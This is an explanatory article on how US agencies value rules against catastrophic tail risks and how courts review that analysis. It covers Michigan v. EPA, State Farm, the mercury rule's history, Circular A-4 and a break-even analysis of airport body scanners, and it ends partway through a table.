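# Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic tail risks under judicial review

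## What the agency calculates and what the court reviews

Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic tail risks is the attempt to value government rules that make a disaster less likely. A catastrophic tail risk is a small probability of an extremely large harm, such as a reactor meltdown, a collapse of the banking system or an engineered pandemic. In the United States, Congress passes statutes and leaves much of the detail to federal agencies, which issue binding rules. An agency that wants to impose an expensive rule usually has to show that its benefits justify its costs, first to the White House and then, if somebody sues, to a federal court. The court can cancel the rule if the agency's reasoning fails, which is called vacatur. An agency can use past deaths to estimate the benefits of a rule on car crashes or air pollution, but it has no such record for a disaster that has never happened.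 It must then defend a benefit that consists of reducing an already very small probability.

### The calculation

Agencies value uncertain outcomes by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths counts as ten expected deaths. To compare those deaths with compliance costs, agencies multiply them by the value of a statistical life, the dollar figure they use for one expected death avoided. Federal agencies have recently used about $13 million to $14 million. The figure scales up what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and does not price any identified person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $13 million and, on average, save one of its members.

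Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and guards against one kind of accident that would kill 10,000 people and, without the rule, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll without the rule is ten deaths a year. The rule's value depends on how much it lowers that chance.

| Yearly chance with the rule | Expected deaths avoided per year | Benefit at $13 million a life | Benefit minus cost |
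|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | $65 million | −$35 million |
| about 1 in 4,300 | 7.7 | $100 million | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | $117 million | +$17 million |

The rule fails the cost-benefit test in the top row and passes it in the bottom row, although the accident, the cost and the value of a life are the same in both. The middle row is the result of a break-even analysis, a calculation of how large an unknown benefit or risk reduction must be for a rule to cover its costs. The starting probability matters just as much. If the true chance of the accident without the rule were 1 in 2,000, even a rule that eliminated the danger would produce only $65 million in benefits.

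Nobody has observed any of these probabilities, and waiting would not help much. An industry with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year has about a 95 percent chance of going fifty years without one. At 1 in 10,000, the figure is 99.5 percent. Fifty safe years would therefore do little to show which estimate is right, so the agency has to rely on engineering models, near misses, expert judgment or analogy instead of the accident record.

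The value of a statistical life also stops working as a measure for the most extreme catastrophes. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that adding up the statistical lives of everyone alive would not capture the harm of human extinction, because extinction also prevents all future lives. An accident that kills 10,000 people does not raise this problem, and the difficulty there is almost entirely in estimating the probability.

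### Review inside the White House

The agency sets out its estimates of a rule's costs and benefits in a regulatory impact analysis. This work is still governed by *Executive Order #12866*, which President Bill Clinton signed on September 30, 1993. Under the order, an agency should adopt a rule only on "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs." Ronald Reagan's earlier order had required benefits to "outweigh" costs. The Center for Progressive Reform, which is sceptical of formal cost-benefit analysis, regards the change to "justify" as a small step toward informality.

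The change of verb makes a tail-risk rule somewhat easier to justify. The White House order counts qualitative benefits alongside quantified ones and acknowledges that some effects are hard to quantify but still essential to consider. An agency that estimated $65 million in benefits against $100 million in costs could in principle still find the rule justified if it gave a reasoned account of the benefits left out of the $65 million. But the same order tells agencies to choose the available approach that maximizes net benefits, unless a statute requires something else, so a large quantified shortfall would need extensive explanation.

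Agencies must do the fullest analysis for rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to materially harm such things as jobs, public health or a sector of the economy. They must assess benefits, costs and reasonably feasible alternatives, with numbers as far as feasible, and explain why they prefer their own plan. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, describes the method. Bull and Ellig (2017), in *Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, report that federal agencies published 14,795 regulations between 2008 and 2013, of which about 9.5 percent went through White House review and only 2 percent were economically significant. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated July 19, still applies the $100 million test to each pending rule.

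The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules before publication. It normally has 90 days, which the budget director can extend once by up to 30 days. The agency head can also ask for more time. OIRA can return a draft for further consideration with a written explanation. The agency generally may not publish the rule until the review ends or the deadline passes. If OIRA and the agency cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to the President, or to the Vice President acting at the President's request.

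Two orders from President Donald Trump's second term have changed these requirements. Clinton's order exempted independent regulatory agencies from this review, but the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) brings them into it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one they issue. A favourable cost-benefit analysis is therefore no longer enough by itself for an agency to issue a new rule.

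All of this begins only after an agency decides to propose a rule. Livermore considers that the system's main weakness in dealing with catastrophic risks, more serious than any flaw in the calculations. He thinks government inaction is far more likely than imprudent action to worsen such risks, yet OIRA does not review decisions to do nothing, and courts generally will not hear the argument that an agency should have spent its time on a more valuable rule. He proposes a standing review, led by OIRA, to look for worthwhile measures against catastrophic risks before any agency has proposed one.

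### What the statute allows

An executive order cannot override a statute, and Clinton's order applies only to the extent the law permits. The statute therefore determines whether an agency may base its decision on a comparison of costs and benefits. Some statutes forbid agencies from considering cost, some allow it, and some require it.

The standard example of a prohibition on considering cost is the Supreme Court's decision in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tightened its air quality standards for ozone and soot in 1997, and industry wanted it to consider the cost. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the Clean Air Act "unambiguously bars cost considerations" when the EPA sets those standards, as quoted in CBS News' *What Price Pollution?* Under such a statute, the example rule would not fail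 for costing $100 million and returning $65 million, because the agency would set the standard by the statute's own criteria, without considering cost.

Eight years later, by contrast, the Court let the EPA compare costs with benefits under the Clean Water Act. The syllabus of the Supreme Court's *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc* (2009) describes how power plants draw in water for cooling through structures that crush fish and other organisms against screens or suck them into the system. The Act calls for the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact" and does not mention cost-benefit analysis. A federal appeals court had held that the EPA could not use such analysis. The Supreme Court reversed, again in an opinion by Scalia, by a vote that SCOTUSblog's *Entergy Corp. v. EPA* records as 6 to 3. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper,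 Inc* summarizes the holding: the EPA reasonably concluded that the statute did not categorically forbid comparing costs with benefits.

The decision mattered beyond its facts because some scholars had read earlier cases the opposite way. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper* (2009), cites Amy Sinden's argument that *Whitman* rested partly on a presumption that Congress has not authorized the agency to consider cost where a statute is ambiguous. That presumption is hard to maintain after *Entergy*. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court went further and read even the bare word "appropriate" as calling for attention to cost.

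Bull and Ellig note that Congress has required some independent agencies to conduct economic analysis, and that the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act has requirements similar to those of Clinton's order, though with many exceptions. An agency can fulfill a duty to prepare an analysis and still adopt a rule whose quantified costs exceed its quantified benefits, unless a statute also requires benefits to exceed costs.

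### What a court asks

A company that thinks the White House approved a bad analysis cannot sue over the approval. Section 10 of the White House order limits the order to the internal management of the government and disclaims any right enforceable in court. But it leaves other routes to judicial review unchanged, and courts can consider the analysis through them. The regulatory impact analysis becomes part of the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasoning behind the rule, and Livermore notes that judges review that record when someone challenges the agency's decision. An agency that relies on its analysis has to defend it in court.

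Challengers typically sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. For most rules, the Act requires public notice, a chance to comment and a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. It directs courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not ..." Those words cover both the agency's legal authority and the quality of its reasons. Bolinder (2026) insists that a court must establish what power Congress granted, and whether the agency stayed within it, before it looks at the reasoning.

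Courts do not defer to an agency's view of its own legal authority. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine (1984), they had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. *Entergy* itself is probably safe, since the Court said that it was not calling into question earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*. But if a new statute also didn't mention cost-benefit analysis, an agency that wanted to read it as permitting such analysis would have to persuade the court that this was the best reading, not just a reasonable one.

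After *Loper Bright*, courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. The Supreme Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act prescribes deference on those matters but not on questions of law. It added that Congress can delegate discretion to an agency, for instance with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". A reviewing court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Whether a rule cuts the chance of an accident to 1 in 2,000 or to 1 in 10,000 is a question of fact and prediction, so courts review the agency's answer deferentially.

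Courts still defer only if the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation. They check this through arbitrary-and-capricious review, using the test Justice White set out in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). A rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a result so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view could explain it. How the test treats cost depends on the statute. Under the Clean Air Act provision in *Whitman*, cost is a forbidden factor. Where a statute calls for attention to cost, an agency that leaves it out has ignored an important aspect of the problem.

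The *State Farm* case arose from the repeal of a 1977 Department of Transportation rule that required carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts. The department's safety agency thought these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but it rescinded the rule in 1981. By then, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and passengers could easily detach most of those belts permanently. Belt use had to rise by 13 percentage points to justify the rule's cost of roughly $1 billion, and the agency said it could not reliably predict a rise of even 5 points.

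All nine justices agreed that the agency had to explain why it had not kept a requirement for airbags alone, an option it had never discussed. Five also rejected its reasoning on belts. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled among drivers whose cars had automatic belts. White allowed the agency to doubt that those results would apply to everyone, but he faulted it for overlooking that an automatic belt, unlike a manual one, keeps working without further effort once reattached. The four dissenters on this point thought the explanation adequate, though not a model one. They added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reappraise costs and benefits. The Justice Department later told the Court that, after the case went back to the agency, the Secretary of Transportation reversed the repeal and required passive restraints in all new cars, phased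 in over four years from September 1986.

Two parts of the opinion bear directly on rules against unprecedented disasters. First, White accepted that data often fail to settle a regulatory question, that an agency must then use judgment, and that serious uncertainty can justify a decision if the record supports it and the agency explains it. Merely reciting the words "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. Second, he held that the standard of review is the same whichever way the agency moves, so an agency that regulates despite uncertainty owes the same explanation as one that repeals a rule. That explanation may be harder to give for a disaster that has never happened. In *State Farm*, everyone accepted that seat belts save lives when people wear them, and the doubt was about how many people would. With an unprecedented disaster, there is also doubt about whether the danger is real and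 whether the rule does anything about it.

Courts also judge a rule only by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Industry lawyers offered the Court several arguments against an airbag requirement, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The Court refused to consider them because the agency had not relied on them. If the agency in the worked example had published an estimate of 1 in 2,000, its lawyers could not defend the rule in court by arguing for 1 in 10,000.

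How strict this review will be in future is less certain. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that courts should give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and content of environmental impact statements. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the decision clarified the existing standard, modified it or announced a new one. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* describes the decision and *Loper Bright* as together leaving questions of law to courts and giving agencies the lead on technical and policy judgments.

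Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, thinks a Supreme Court majority committed to statutory text could overrule *State Farm*, although the Court still relies on that duty, including in a unanimous 2025 decision. When Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, the leading precedent on "arbitrary and capricious" was a 1935 decision that upheld a rule because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification for it. Pierce hopes the Court will not return to that test, because he expects policy to change sharply with every new president if agencies need not support their reversals with evidence. Under the 1935 test, an agency could adopt or repeal a rule against a catastrophic risk without defending any probability.

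## Michigan v. EPA and the duty to consider cost

Under *State Farm*, an agency loses if it ignores an important aspect of the problem. In *Michigan v. EPA*, decided 5–4 on June 29, 2015, the Supreme Court treated cost as such an aspect where Congress had told an agency to regulate if regulation was "appropriate and necessary". The case concerned mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. These pollutants harm people steadily and in small doses, so it was not a tail-risk case. But EPA had put a dollar value on only a small part of the benefit it sought, much as an agency regulating against an unprecedented disaster would.

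### EPA's decision to regulate

For most industries, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to decide whether to regulate toxic emissions based only on their quantity and effects. EPA considers cost later, when it sets the limits. Congress treated power plants differently in 1990. As Justice Elena Kagan (2015) explains in her dissent in *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Congress had just created a program against acid rain, and many people expected it to cut the plants' toxic emissions as a side effect. Congress therefore told EPA to study the remaining health hazards first, and to regulate the plants only if it found this "appropriate and necessary" in light of the study.

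EPA finished the study in 1998. It found that the acid rain program had not curbed the toxic emissions and that coal plants were on course to increase them by as much as 30 percent over the next decade. Children whose mothers took in high doses of mercury during pregnancy had shown delayed walking and talking, among other problems. In 2000 EPA found regulation "appropriate", because the pollutants posed significant hazards and plants could control them, and "necessary", because the Act's other requirements would not solve the problem. EPA reaffirmed the finding when it issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in 2012, and said that cost was irrelevant to the initial decision whether to regulate.

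EPA estimated that the rule would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year. It could quantify only $4 million to $6 million a year in benefits from reducing the toxic pollutants themselves, so the costs were 1,600 to 2,400 times the quantified benefits. That benefit estimate covered only the IQ points that children would otherwise lose because their mothers ate freshwater fish caught by recreational anglers. EPA thought there were many other health benefits but could not quantify them.

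The regulatory impact analysis nevertheless reported total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year. Nearly all of this came from co-benefits, which are benefits other than reducing the harm the rule targets. Power plants emit toxic metals mostly as part of larger quantities of particles, as EPA explains in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), so equipment that captures the particles also captures the metals. Equipment that controls acid gases also removes sulfur dioxide, which forms fine particles in the air. Fine particles cause heart and lung disease, and EPA had good data on how many people they kill. It expected the rule to prevent between 4,200 and 11,000 premature deaths a year.

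### The three opinions

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, read "appropriate" as a broad term that naturally includes all the relevant factors. He thought it was not even rational, let alone appropriate, to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits. By cost he meant any disadvantage, including harm to health. The government had conceded that, under its reading, EPA would find regulation appropriate even if the control technology damaged health more than the emissions did.

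Scalia also relied on the surrounding text in the same paragraph of the Act, where Congress had ordered a separate study of mercury covering health effects, environmental effects and the cost of controls. EPA had cited that study as a reason to consider environmental effects but disregarded what it implied about cost. Scalia thought *Whitman* did not help the agency because the provision in that case required EPA to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", a much narrower instruction than "appropriate and necessary".

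EPA mainly argued that it had considered cost later, when it wrote the emission limits. Scalia compared this to deciding that it is "appropriate" to buy a Ferrari without thinking about cost, because one plans to consider it when choosing the sound system. EPA also could not rely on its favourable cost-benefit analysis to defend the finding, because courts judge a rule only by the reasons the agency gave, and EPA had conceded that the analysis played no part in the finding.

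Kagan, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor, agreed that the rule would have been unreasonable if EPA had given cost no thought at all. She thought EPA had considered it at nearly every later stage. The Act made EPA group similar plants and set a minimum standard, or "floor", at the average emissions of the best-performing 12 percent of each group. The profit-seeking businesses that ran those plants had already found their emission levels affordable. EPA subdivided coal and oil plants into finer groups, so that each plant had to match only others with similar technology, and let a site average emissions across its units. It declined to set standards stricter than the floor for almost every kind of plant because the extra cost would not be reasonable. She adapted Scalia's analogy, comparing EPA to a driver who decides without first checking prices to replace worn brake pads, knowing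 there will be time to shop around.

Justice Kagan also pointed out that EPA made its finding years before it designed the limits, so it could not yet know what they would cost. The same problem arises in much risk regulation. Scalia answered, in effect, that a preliminary estimate would do.

The dispute depends largely on whether any of the later stages could have led EPA to decide against regulating. Kagan pointed to the cost-benefit review under the White House order, but that order cannot override a statute, and the Act required EPA to set the floors once it had made its finding. Cost could still affect how EPA grouped the plants and whether it went further than the floor, but not whether there would be a floor. The majority's argument is therefore stronger on this point. Kagan's is stronger on the outcome, since the Court faulted EPA for ignoring cost in a rule whose estimated benefits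 were at least three times its costs.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority and wrote separately to attack *Chevron*. EPA had asked the Court to defer to its reading of the statute. Thomas thought such deference either takes from judges the duty to interpret the law independently or gives agencies a power to make law that belongs to Congress. The majority did not make this argument. Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015) observed that Scalia applied the usual *Chevron* test and disagreed with Kagan only about the result. The end of *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* probably does not weaken *Michigan*, because EPA's reading had failed even under *Chevron*'s more lenient test. The Court cited *Michigan* in *Loper Bright* for an example of a statute that leaves an agency with flexibility.

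### What the Court held and what it left open

The Court held that EPA had to consider cost, including the cost of compliance, before deciding whether regulation was "appropriate and necessary." In context, that phrase required at least some attention to cost. The Court expressly declined to hold that EPA must conduct a formal cost-benefit analysis that assigns a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage. It left the agency to decide, within the limits of reasonable interpretation, how to account for cost.

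The Court sent the case back without holding that $9.6 billion was too much to pay for the reduction in toxic emissions. The appeals court left the standards in force while EPA reconsidered.

The Court also did not decide whether EPA could count the co-benefits. Scalia said it did not need to, because EPA had not relied on them in its finding. The argument for counting them is that an avoided death is a benefit whichever pollutant would have caused it. Scalia's reasoning supports this to some extent, since if an agency must count every disadvantage of a rule, including harmful side effects on health, it is hard to see why it should leave out the good ones. The argument against is that Congress regulated fine particles under other parts of the Clean Air Act, with their own procedures and limits. If co-benefits count, an agency could use a weak case against mercury to impose controls on particles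 that it had no authority to impose directly. Chief Justice John Roberts raised this concern at oral argument.

Whether an agency may count incidental benefits matters for rules against disasters, because many safety measures also prevent ordinary accidents. An agency might be able to show from past records that a rule would avoid $80 million a year in small accidents, but have only an expert guess about the catastrophe that prompted it. If a court lets the agency count the small accidents, preventing the catastrophe has to justify only the remaining cost. Otherwise, the agency has to justify the full cost with the guess. An agency can reduce this legal risk by finding a statute that covers both kinds of accident, so that neither benefit is incidental, and by relying on both benefits from the start.

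### How far the ruling reaches

Lawyers have drawn different rules from the opinion. The narrowest is that it settles only the meaning of one phrase in one provision on power plants. Scalia acknowledged that "appropriate and necessary" does not always include cost, and part of his argument rested on the neighbouring mercury study, which other statutes do not have. On this view, a safety agency with a differently worded statute could still lose for ignoring cost, but *Michigan* would not settle the matter.

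A broader reading is that an agency must consider cost under any open-ended statute unless Congress indicates otherwise. Both main opinions strongly support this reading, and it fits them better than the competing readings do. Scalia wrote, about regulation in general, that reasonable regulation ordinarily requires attention to the advantages and disadvantages of a decision. Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, went at least as far. She wrote that unless Congress signals otherwise, an agency has to consider costs "in some manner" before it places heavy burdens on the businesses it regulates. The justices therefore hardly disagreed on this point. The following year, a federal trial judge applied *Michigan* to financial regulation in *MetLife v. FSOC*.

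Under such a presumption, an agency that cannot quantify its main benefit can still succeed. Its duty is to consider cost, and the cost of a safety measure is usually easier to estimate than the benefit. The agency would have to estimate what the rule costs, describe the harm it is meant to prevent, and explain why preventing that harm is worth the money. It could use a break-even analysis to explain this. In the mercury case, the unquantified direct benefits would have had to be worth nearly $9.6 billion a year for the rule to cover its costs without co-benefits. At $13 million a life, that is about 740 deaths a year, or an equivalent amount of illness and disability. EPA could then have argued about whether mercury and the other pollutants plausibly do that much harm.

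The most demanding reading of *Michigan* is that a regulation's costs must not be badly out of proportion to its benefits. Scalia's opinion offers some support. He wrote that no regulation is appropriate if it does "significantly more harm than good", and he remarked on paying billions for a few dollars in benefits. Kagan quoted a similar concern from Justice Breyer in *Entergy*, about imposing "massive costs far in excess of any benefit." But the Court struck the finding down because EPA had ignored cost, and it did not say what ratio it would accept. The passages on proportion explain why cost is relevant rather than setting a test that the mercury rule failed.

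Even so, a cautious agency should prepare for such a test, and the result would depend on the probability of the disaster. In the earlier example, a $100 million rule halved a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, which produced $65 million in benefits. Few judges would call those costs badly out of proportion. If the chance was only 1 in a million, even eliminating it would save 0.01 expected deaths a year, worth $130,000, and the costs would be about 770 times the benefits. If a court tolerated costs of up to ten times the benefits, the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of the accident by at least 1 in 13,000. An agency doesn't need a precise probability to meet that standard, but it needs some basis for thinking that the chance is not far smaller.

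An agency that declines to give any number is safest in court under the narrow reading, reasonably safe under the presumption if it explains itself well, and vulnerable under a test of proportion. It would be most vulnerable if the court compared costs only with the benefits the agency had quantified. By that measure, the mercury rule's costs were far out of proportion to its benefits, but only because EPA could quantify so few of the rule's effects.

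### The mercury finding after 2015

EPA has since reversed its position on the finding with each change of party in the White House, each time saying it was following *Michigan*. In April 2016, under President Barack Obama, it found that regulation was still appropriate and necessary after considering cost. Its preferred method was to ask whether the industry could reasonably bear the expense. It compared the $9.6 billion with the power sector's annual sales and usual capital spending, considered the likely effect on electricity prices, and concluded that the cost was reasonable given the hazards. As an alternative, it offered the formal analysis with the co-benefits included.

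In May 2020, under Trump, EPA reversed the finding. It objected that the 2016 method showed only that plants could afford the rule, not that the rule was worth the cost. EPA compared the billions of dollars in costs with the $4 million to $6 million in quantified direct benefits, concluded that the unquantified benefits could not close the gap, and refused to give the co-benefits equal weight. But it left the 2012 limits in force.

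The objection to the affordability test is serious. A rich industry can afford many measures that do no good, and a regulator that looks only at revenue could justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster. The 2020 method has the opposite defect. EPA formally considered the benefits it could not quantify, but gave them so little weight that the result depended on which effects had dollar values. An agency that applied this approach to a tail risk could not regulate until someone produced an accepted estimate of the probability.

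President Joe Biden's EPA restored the finding on March 6, 2023. It weighed all the circumstances, including unquantified harms and the people most exposed to them, and again offered a formal cost-benefit analysis as a second, independent basis. It also concluded that its original estimate of annual compliance costs was probably billions of dollars too high. No court ruled on whether the 2016 or 2020 approach satisfied *Michigan* before the next administration replaced it, so the method of accounting for cost is still as unsettled as it was after Scalia's opinion.

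The dispute then moved from the finding to the emission limits. In May 2024 EPA cut the particle emissions allowed from existing coal plants by two-thirds, required continuous monitoring, and tightened the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. In February 2026, during Trump's second term, it repealed all three changes. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares the official analyses of the two rules, which cover the same ten years. The figures below are present values at a 3 percent discount rate, in 2019 dollars for the 2024 analysis and 2024 dollars for the 2026 analysis.

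| Effect, 2028 to 2037 | 2024 analysis of the tighter limits | 2026 analysis of the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | $790 million cost | $670 million saving |
| Fine particles and ozone | $260 million health benefit | No dollar value |
| Carbon dioxide | $130 million climate benefit | No dollar value |
| Mercury and other toxic metals | No dollar value | No dollar value |

In 2024 EPA adopted limits whose monetized benefits fell about $400 million short of their costs. It justified them partly by health gains it could not put in dollars, especially for people who eat a lot of fish. In 2026 it cited uncertainty as its reason for not assigning dollar values to the health and climate effects of the repeal. Its totals therefore included the savings but no offsetting losses, although EPA acknowledged that particles and ozone damage health and expected mercury emissions to be 23 percent higher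 in 2030 and 2035.

Hart-Curran notes that EPA relied on *Michigan* for both rules. The agency cited the case in 2024 to show that it had properly considered cost, and in 2026 to argue that broad terms such as "necessary" call for weighing costs against anticipated benefits. The 2026 reading goes somewhat beyond the opinion, since Scalia's argument was mostly about "appropriate", but it is consistent with the presumption that both main opinions support.

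EPA also announced that it would give cost extra weight wherever the remaining cancer risk from an industry was below 1 in a million. The agency had estimated the highest lifetime risk from coal plants at 0.3 in a million. The threshold applies to the most exposed individual and would be a poor guide to a catastrophe because it ignores how many people are exposed. A lifetime risk of 1 in a million means 0.1 expected deaths among 100,000 people and 340 among the entire U.S. population.

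Health and environmental groups petitioned against the repeal on March 30, 2026 (Earthjustice 2026). Their case is likely to draw on *State Farm* as much as on *Michigan*. Hart-Curran thinks they may argue that EPA did not adequately explain why it stopped valuing health effects that it had valued two years earlier, or why it considered no standard between the old limit and the new one when most plants already met the new one. The second argument closely resembles the airbag argument that all nine justices accepted in *State Farm* in 1983. On the first, Justice White warned in the same case that an agency cannot justify a decision by reciting uncertainty.

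The repeal took effect on April 27, 2026, according to EPA. On May 18, the challengers asked the appeals court to pause the case for six months so that EPA could act on a request to reconsider the repeal. EPA and industry groups responded on May 28, the last entry in a timeline kept by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The 2023 finding still stands because EPA chose not to reopen it.

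### *Michigan* as a reason to repeal rules

The Trump administration has also used *Michigan* against regulation in general. In an April 9, 2025 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, Trump told agencies to review their existing rules against ten Supreme Court decisions and repeal the unlawful ones. The memorandum lists *Michigan* fourth and does not explain what the decision requires.

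The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Repeal of Regulations That Are Unlawful* (2025) states that the Court held that an agency violates the Administrative Procedure Act if it regulates without properly considering costs as well as benefits. It concludes that agencies must repeal any rule whose costs "are not justified by the public benefits", or for which nobody conducted such an analysis. This goes well beyond the opinion, which interpreted a phrase in the Clean Air Act. The Court required the agency to consider cost, which is different from requiring that benefits justify costs, and it expressly did not require a formal analysis.

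The budget office's guidance followed on May 7. *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (Clark, 2025), usually cited as M-25-28, repeats the fact sheet's test but exempts cases where a statute "expressly" precludes considering cost. The exception is an improvement, but it may be too narrow. The provision in *Whitman* does not expressly forbid EPA to consider cost. The Court inferred the prohibition from the instruction to protect public health and from the rest of the Act.

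The opinion and the guidance differ greatly for a rule against a catastrophic tail risk. An agency would probably satisfy *Michigan* if it estimated the rule's cost, explained the danger and admitted that it could not state a probability. Under M-25-28, officials could still list the rule for repeal if they judged that its benefits did not justify its costs, and that judgment would be easy to reach without a stated probability.

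Trump also told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without public notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip these steps for good cause, and he reasoned that comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects in *Deregulatory Steamroller* that the law requires notice and comment. In the autumn, the budget office set deadlines of 14 or 28 days for White House review of deregulatory actions and again directed agencies to forgo comment on such repeals, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025).

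Neither the memorandum nor the guidance binds a court. If an agency repealed a safety rule on the ground that *Michigan* made it unlawful, a court would decide that legal question for itself under *Loper Bright*. If the agency had considered cost when it adopted the rule, its claim would probably fail. The agency would do better to argue that it now weighs the costs and benefits differently, because courts review such policy judgments deferentially, but skipping public comment would then be much harder to justify. EPA took this slower route with the mercury limits. It published a proposal in June 2025, received comments from environmental groups and sixteen states, and issued the final repeal eight months later.

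## Circular A-4 on catastrophic outcomes: 2003, 2023 and 2025

*Michigan* left agencies to decide how to account for cost, and most of them look to Circular A-4 for the method. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued the circular in September 2003. According to the White House's *Regulatory Matters* page, OMB replaced it in November 2023 with a 93-page version, nearly twice as long. OMB restored the 2003 text in February 2025. Under either version, an agency may propose a rule against a disaster that has never happened, but the two differ in how much they help the agency value preventing it.

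### The 2003 text

The original circular applied to proposed rules from January 2004 and to final rules a year later, according to OMB's announcement. The circular set out three levels of uncertainty analysis. At a minimum, an agency should describe the main uncertainties in words. Where possible, it should also vary the doubtful assumptions and report how the result changes. For rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, it should carry out a formal probability analysis, assigning a range of probabilities to each uncertain input and calculating the resulting spread of net benefits.

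The earlier example of a $100 million rule against an accident that would kill 10,000 people may be too small to trigger the last requirement, but it shows why the range of estimates matters. Suppose experts think the yearly chance of the accident is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and the rule would halve it. The benefits would be $6.5 million, $65 million or $650 million a year. They would be less than the cost in the first two cases, so an agency that used only the middle estimate would reject the rule, even though its average benefit is about $240 million, more than twice its cost.

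To calculate that average, the experts had to estimate how likely each case was. When the science is too uncertain to estimate those probabilities, the 2003 circular lets an agency present separate scenarios, along with any evidence that might suggest which is most likely. The agency in the example would then report three separate results, one strongly in favour of the rule and two against it. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, objects that the passage gives no guidance on how to develop scenarios or what to do with the results. This gap is serious for catastrophic risks because the decision can depend entirely on which scenario the agency believes.

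The 2003 circular also told agencies to generally assume that society is risk neutral, meaning that it regards a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. An agency could assume otherwise if it explained why.

The text did not discuss catastrophic risks as such, but some of its general instructions bear on them. Analyses were to focus on U.S. citizens and residents, report any effects abroad separately, and cover a period long enough to include all the important benefits and costs. Because future citizens cannot take part in decisions that affect them, the circular also suggested that agencies add an explicit discussion of those citizens' interests to the usual calculation.

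### Break-even analysis and the airport scanners

Break-even analysis is the most useful tool in the 2003 text for an agency that cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It calculates how likely the catastrophe would have to be to justify the rule's cost.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used the method for airport body scanners. The agency sped up their installation after a passenger tried to blow up a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 with explosives hidden in his underwear. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that TSA should have sought public comment first, but let the scanning continue. TSA proposed a rule in 2013 and issued the final version in 2016. It knew roughly what the scanners cost but had no accepted figure for the chance of an attack.

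Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, had published their own break-even calculation in 2011. It takes four steps:

1. Estimate the yearly cost. They expected the scanners to cost $1.2 billion a year by 2014.
2. Estimate the loss from a successful attack. They used a range of $2 billion to $50 billion for the bombing of an airliner, including the wider economic damage.
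3. Estimate how much the scanners reduce the risk beyond what other security measures already achieve. They assumed 5 to 10 percent.
4. Divide the cost by the loss multiplied by the risk reduction. The result is the number of attacks a year at which the scanners pay for themselves.

At the midpoints of their ranges, the scanners would save 7.5 percent of $26 billion, or $1.95 billion, for each attack that terrorists would otherwise carry out. Dividing $1.2 billion by $1.95 billion gives 0.62 attacks a year. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a lower cost of roughly $375 million a year, based on TSA's projection of about $1.5 billion for the four years from 2012 to 2015.

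| Loss from one attack | Risk reduction | Break-even attacks per year at $1.2 billion | Break-even attacks per year at $375 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 5% | 12 | 3.75 |
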